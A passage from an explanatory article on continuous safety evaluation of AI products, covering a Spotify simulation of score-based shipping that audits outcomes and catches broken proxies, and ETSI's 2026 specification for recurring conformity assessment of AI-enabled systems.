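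Even a passed equivalence test covers only what the suite measures. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, studied a related problem with product quality. Many companies test a change to an AI product offline, then try it on a share of their users. A company could save time by running user trials only for changes with middling offline scores, shipping those that score very well and rejecting those that score very badly. But it would then stop learning whether good scores still lead to good outcomes, because it wouldn't measure outcomes for the changes it shipped on scores alone.

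His simulation shows how long such a failure can go unnoticed. From the seventh period on, changes that raised the offline score by more than a certain amount became steadily worse for users, as might happen when a team learns to optimize for the test. The pipeline shipped about 19 of 150 candidate changes per period. It was meant to keep the share of harmful changes among those shipped below 10%, but that share rose to 31%. A monitor that used only the ordinary user trials detected the break in 1.7% of simulations.

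To solve this, Schultzberg also measured the effect on users of a random 40% of the changes that would have shipped on scores alone. A sequential detector run on these audits found the break in 96% of simulations, after a median of 3.5 periods, and raised a false alarm before the break in 2.5%. Schultzberg also tried refitting the shipping rule to a moving window of audits. Refitting cut the number of harmful changes after the break from 59 to 31 per simulation, while the detector cut it to 23. With refitting, changes still ship on scores that no longer predict outcomes, whereas an alarm from the detector sends every change back to user trials.

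Safety teams can't simply copy the 40% rate. In the simulation it produced about 7.6 audits per period, so the detector had about 27 audits at the median delay. A team that ships one model update a month would need more than two years to collect that many, even if it audited every update. It should therefore audit every update, and do so more thoroughly. The outcomes also differ, since Schultzberg's paper concerns measures such as clicks and resolved support tickets. The closest equivalent for safety is probably human review of a random sample of real conversations, together with new attacks by people who haven't seen the test suite.

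### What ETSI requires of recurring assessment

The European standards body ETSI covers this kind of repeated testing in its specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). In each assessment cycle, the assessor takes measurements, collects evidence and reports an updated verdict on whether the system meets its requirements. Each cycle must start with a defined trigger. Proactive triggers are planned, such as a scheduled review or a system update, and reactive ones respond to events such as data drift, worse performance or a security anomaly. In the running example, the nightly schedule and the update test are proactive triggers, and an alarm on Page's chart would be a reactive trigger for a fuller assessment.

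ETSI also sets rules for the measurements themselves:

- The organisation must state how often it evaluates each requirement and how long it keeps the results.
- It must justify any pass mark by the system's intended use and deployment context, and relate it to the system's risk class.
- It must identify known sources of uncertainty, including randomness in the AI system and in the testing tools, and should quantify the variation or document it in some other way.
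- If a testing tool itself contains AI, the assessment of uncertainty must cover that part too.

The last rule applies to almost every safety suite, because the judge is usually a model. Null tests and repeated scoring of stored responses would supply the evidence. But these rules don't prescribe a window, a statistical test or a minimum power, so an organisation could apparently satisfy them with ten prompts a night, as long as it documented how uncertain the results were.

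The specification has stakeholders approve the method separately from the results. They review the results frequently, but approve the method once and then again only after significant changes to the system, its data or its requirements. A baseline reset changes the meaning of every later result, so it is better to treat it as a change of method, which needs stakeholder approval, than to leave the decision to whoever is handling the alarm.

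ETSI offers this procedure as a way to meet the aims of the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require it. ETSI expects that future harmonised standards, the technical rules that support EU laws, will probably require continuous assessment. It also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke automatically using current data. If that software relied on a chart with an average run length of 338 nights, an unchanged model would lose its certificate about once a year, so an alarm should lead to a retest with fresh prompts before the certification body revokes the certificate.
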